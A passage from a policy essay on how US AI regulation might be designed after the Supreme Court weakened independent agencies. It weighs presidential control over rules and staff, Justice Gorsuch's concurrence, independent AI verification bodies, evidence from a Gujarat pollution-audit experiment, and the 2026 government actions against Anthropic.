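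These protections have gaps. Policy statements do not need public comment, although the FTC invited it in July. Courts are also much less willing to review a failure to act. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), they have generally declined to review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. They can order an official to take a specific step required by statute, such as publishing a testing standard by a certain date, but they cannot make a reluctant commission investigate energetically. Congress can partly compensate by writing into the statute a default standard that applies if the commission misses its deadline.

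Narrow statutory language helps for a similar reason. The FTC could attempt its AI statement because the phrase "unfair or deceptive" is so broad. A law that let a commission block a model only for listed dangers, based on specified tests, would make it harder to block one on a political pretext and give judges definite criteria to check. But it would go out of date faster, so Congress would have to keep amending it.

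Even a carefully designed commission would face pressure from the White House before it published a rule. For decades the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the President's budget office, has reviewed important rules from the cabinet departments. Independent agencies were largely exempt until February 2025, when President Trump extended this review to many of them in Executive Order 14215. The order also requires agency staff to follow the legal interpretations of the President and the Attorney General. The President could therefore hold up an AI commission's draft rule or overrule its reading of the law without dismissing anyone. Congress could try to exempt the commission, but commissioners whom the President can fire at will would have good reason to submit their drafts anyway.

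The President can also influence the agency's staff. The law protects ordinary civil servants against dismissal but makes an exception for jobs that involve policy. A 2026 rule applied the exception to tens of thousands more positions, as Justice Gorsuch noted in his *Slaughter* concurrence. If the exception covered the engineers who test AI models, they could lose their jobs over an unwelcome result.

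### Gorsuch's warning about broad powers

Gorsuch joined the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court ruling but wrote a solo concurrence about the powers to write rules and decide cases that Congress had already given to independent agencies. He argued that these powers "have just been reassigned to the President" and was especially concerned about their combined effect. A business out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, but not a hostile rule from a second and a prosecution based on the regulations of a third.

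Justice Gorsuch also explained why Congress would struggle to take the powers back. Congress can delegate a power with a simple majority in each chamber and the President's signature. If a later President vetoes the bill to reclaim it, Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators when everyone votes. Gorsuch called this a "ratchet effect". When Congress creates an AI agency, it can take the fairly simple precaution of making the agency's powers expire after a few years unless Congress renews them. A President could still veto changes to the powers, but they would expire without Congress having to pass a repeal bill.

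Gorsuch expected the courts to impose most of the limits, using existing doctrines. The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving away its lawmaking power. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to exercise an extraordinary regulatory power. The vagueness doctrine requires Congress to define punishable conduct clearly, and the rights to a jury and an independent judge limit what an agency may decide in-house. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), for example, the Court held that the SEC could not impose fines for securities fraud without offering a jury trial.

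These doctrines would restrain a President whether he used an AI commission well or badly. Under Gorsuch's approach, courts might strike down a mandate to keep advanced AI "safe" whoever was in office. Just Security described his concurrence as a celebration of judicial intervention in how Congress organises the bureaucracy. Gorsuch may also lack the votes for the most ambitious part of the concurrence. The Court has not struck down a federal statute under the ordinary nondelegation doctrine since 1935, and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it rejected such a challenge 6–3, with Gorsuch in dissent.

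### Separating testing from enforcement

Another response to *Slaughter* is to give up on independent regulators and try to make the evidence independent instead. In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Andrew Freedman divides AI governance into measuring what a system can do and deciding what to do about it. Elected and accountable officials would still make the decisions. Private bodies called independent verification organisations would do much of the measuring, under standards set by Congress or by regulation. Freedman heads Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model.

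These organisations would report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. They would compete for work, and any that lost its independence would lose its accreditation. Wilf-Townsend favours a similar arrangement because politicians would intervene less often. An official might review an auditor's licence every few years, but could not summarily dismiss its director.

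Several legislatures have taken steps towards independent auditing or verification. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices. The audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Connecticut's AI law sets up a pilot programme for state-approved verification organisations, and Freedman reports that Virginia has also passed a verification bill. The draft Great American AI Act also names such organisations.

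The best evidence on how to design these audits comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid the firm that audited its pollution. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the true figure was 59%.

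For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors randomly, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

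The result is a problem for any version of Freedman's competition in which developers choose their own verifier, since verifiers could win business by being lenient. It also suggests assigning verifiers at random and having a second team check their work, but both would be harder to do for AI. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so random assignment would spread the work among very few clients. A second team can remeasure the dust from a chimney and compare the numbers, but two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

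Constitutional law limits how much authority the verifiers could have. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set terms binding on their competitors. Four years later it upheld a scheme in which private boards proposed coal prices and a federal commission decided them. In *Consumers' Research*, it allowed the Federal Communications Commission to rely on a private company's calculations because the agency kept the final say. Under these cases, a verifier that only reports its findings should be safe, but one whose failed tests automatically kept a model off the market would be much harder to defend.

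Federal supervision makes the scheme lawful, but it also lets the President put pressure on verifiers. In Freedman's design, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation answers to the Commerce Secretary, whom the President can fire at will. An official who can withdraw a verifier's accreditation can threaten it almost as effectively as a President can threaten a commissioner. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring long licences, published grounds for revoking them and a hearing before a judge.

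An administration might still ignore a finding it dislikes. Freedman answers that if the findings are public, Congress and the states can act on them too. This is reasonable as long as states keep the power to regulate, but the FTC is trying to narrow that power with its proposal on Colorado's law. Congress could also require officials to publish their reasons whenever they depart from a verifier's finding. Officials could still ignore the evidence, but a court would then have a record to examine.

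### What the designs would have changed for Anthropic

Supporters of verification often cite the federal government's two actions against Anthropic in 2026. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went beyond the supply chain designation and announced that no company working with the military could do business with Anthropic. Independent test results would hardly have helped, because the two sides disagreed about contract terms, not about what Anthropic's models could do.

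Verification could have made more difference in June. Before fully launching its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had spent two months on a limited release while briefing the government about them. A large group of cybersecurity experts criticised Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order on foreign access within days, but they had not seen the government's evidence. An accredited tester with access to the models could have given Congress and the public an informed second opinion, though it could not have lifted the order.

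Both orders rested on departmental powers, so no quorum or voting rule at an AI commission would have affected them. Ordinary procedural rules might not have applied to the June order either, because Congress exempted decisions under the main export-control statute, passed in 2018, from the Administrative Procedure Act's requirements on public comment and judicial review. To prevent a repeat, Congress would have to amend the defence and export laws, for instance by requiring written reasons and a prompt hearing before an order takes a domestic company's product off the market. A President who valued those powers could veto the change.
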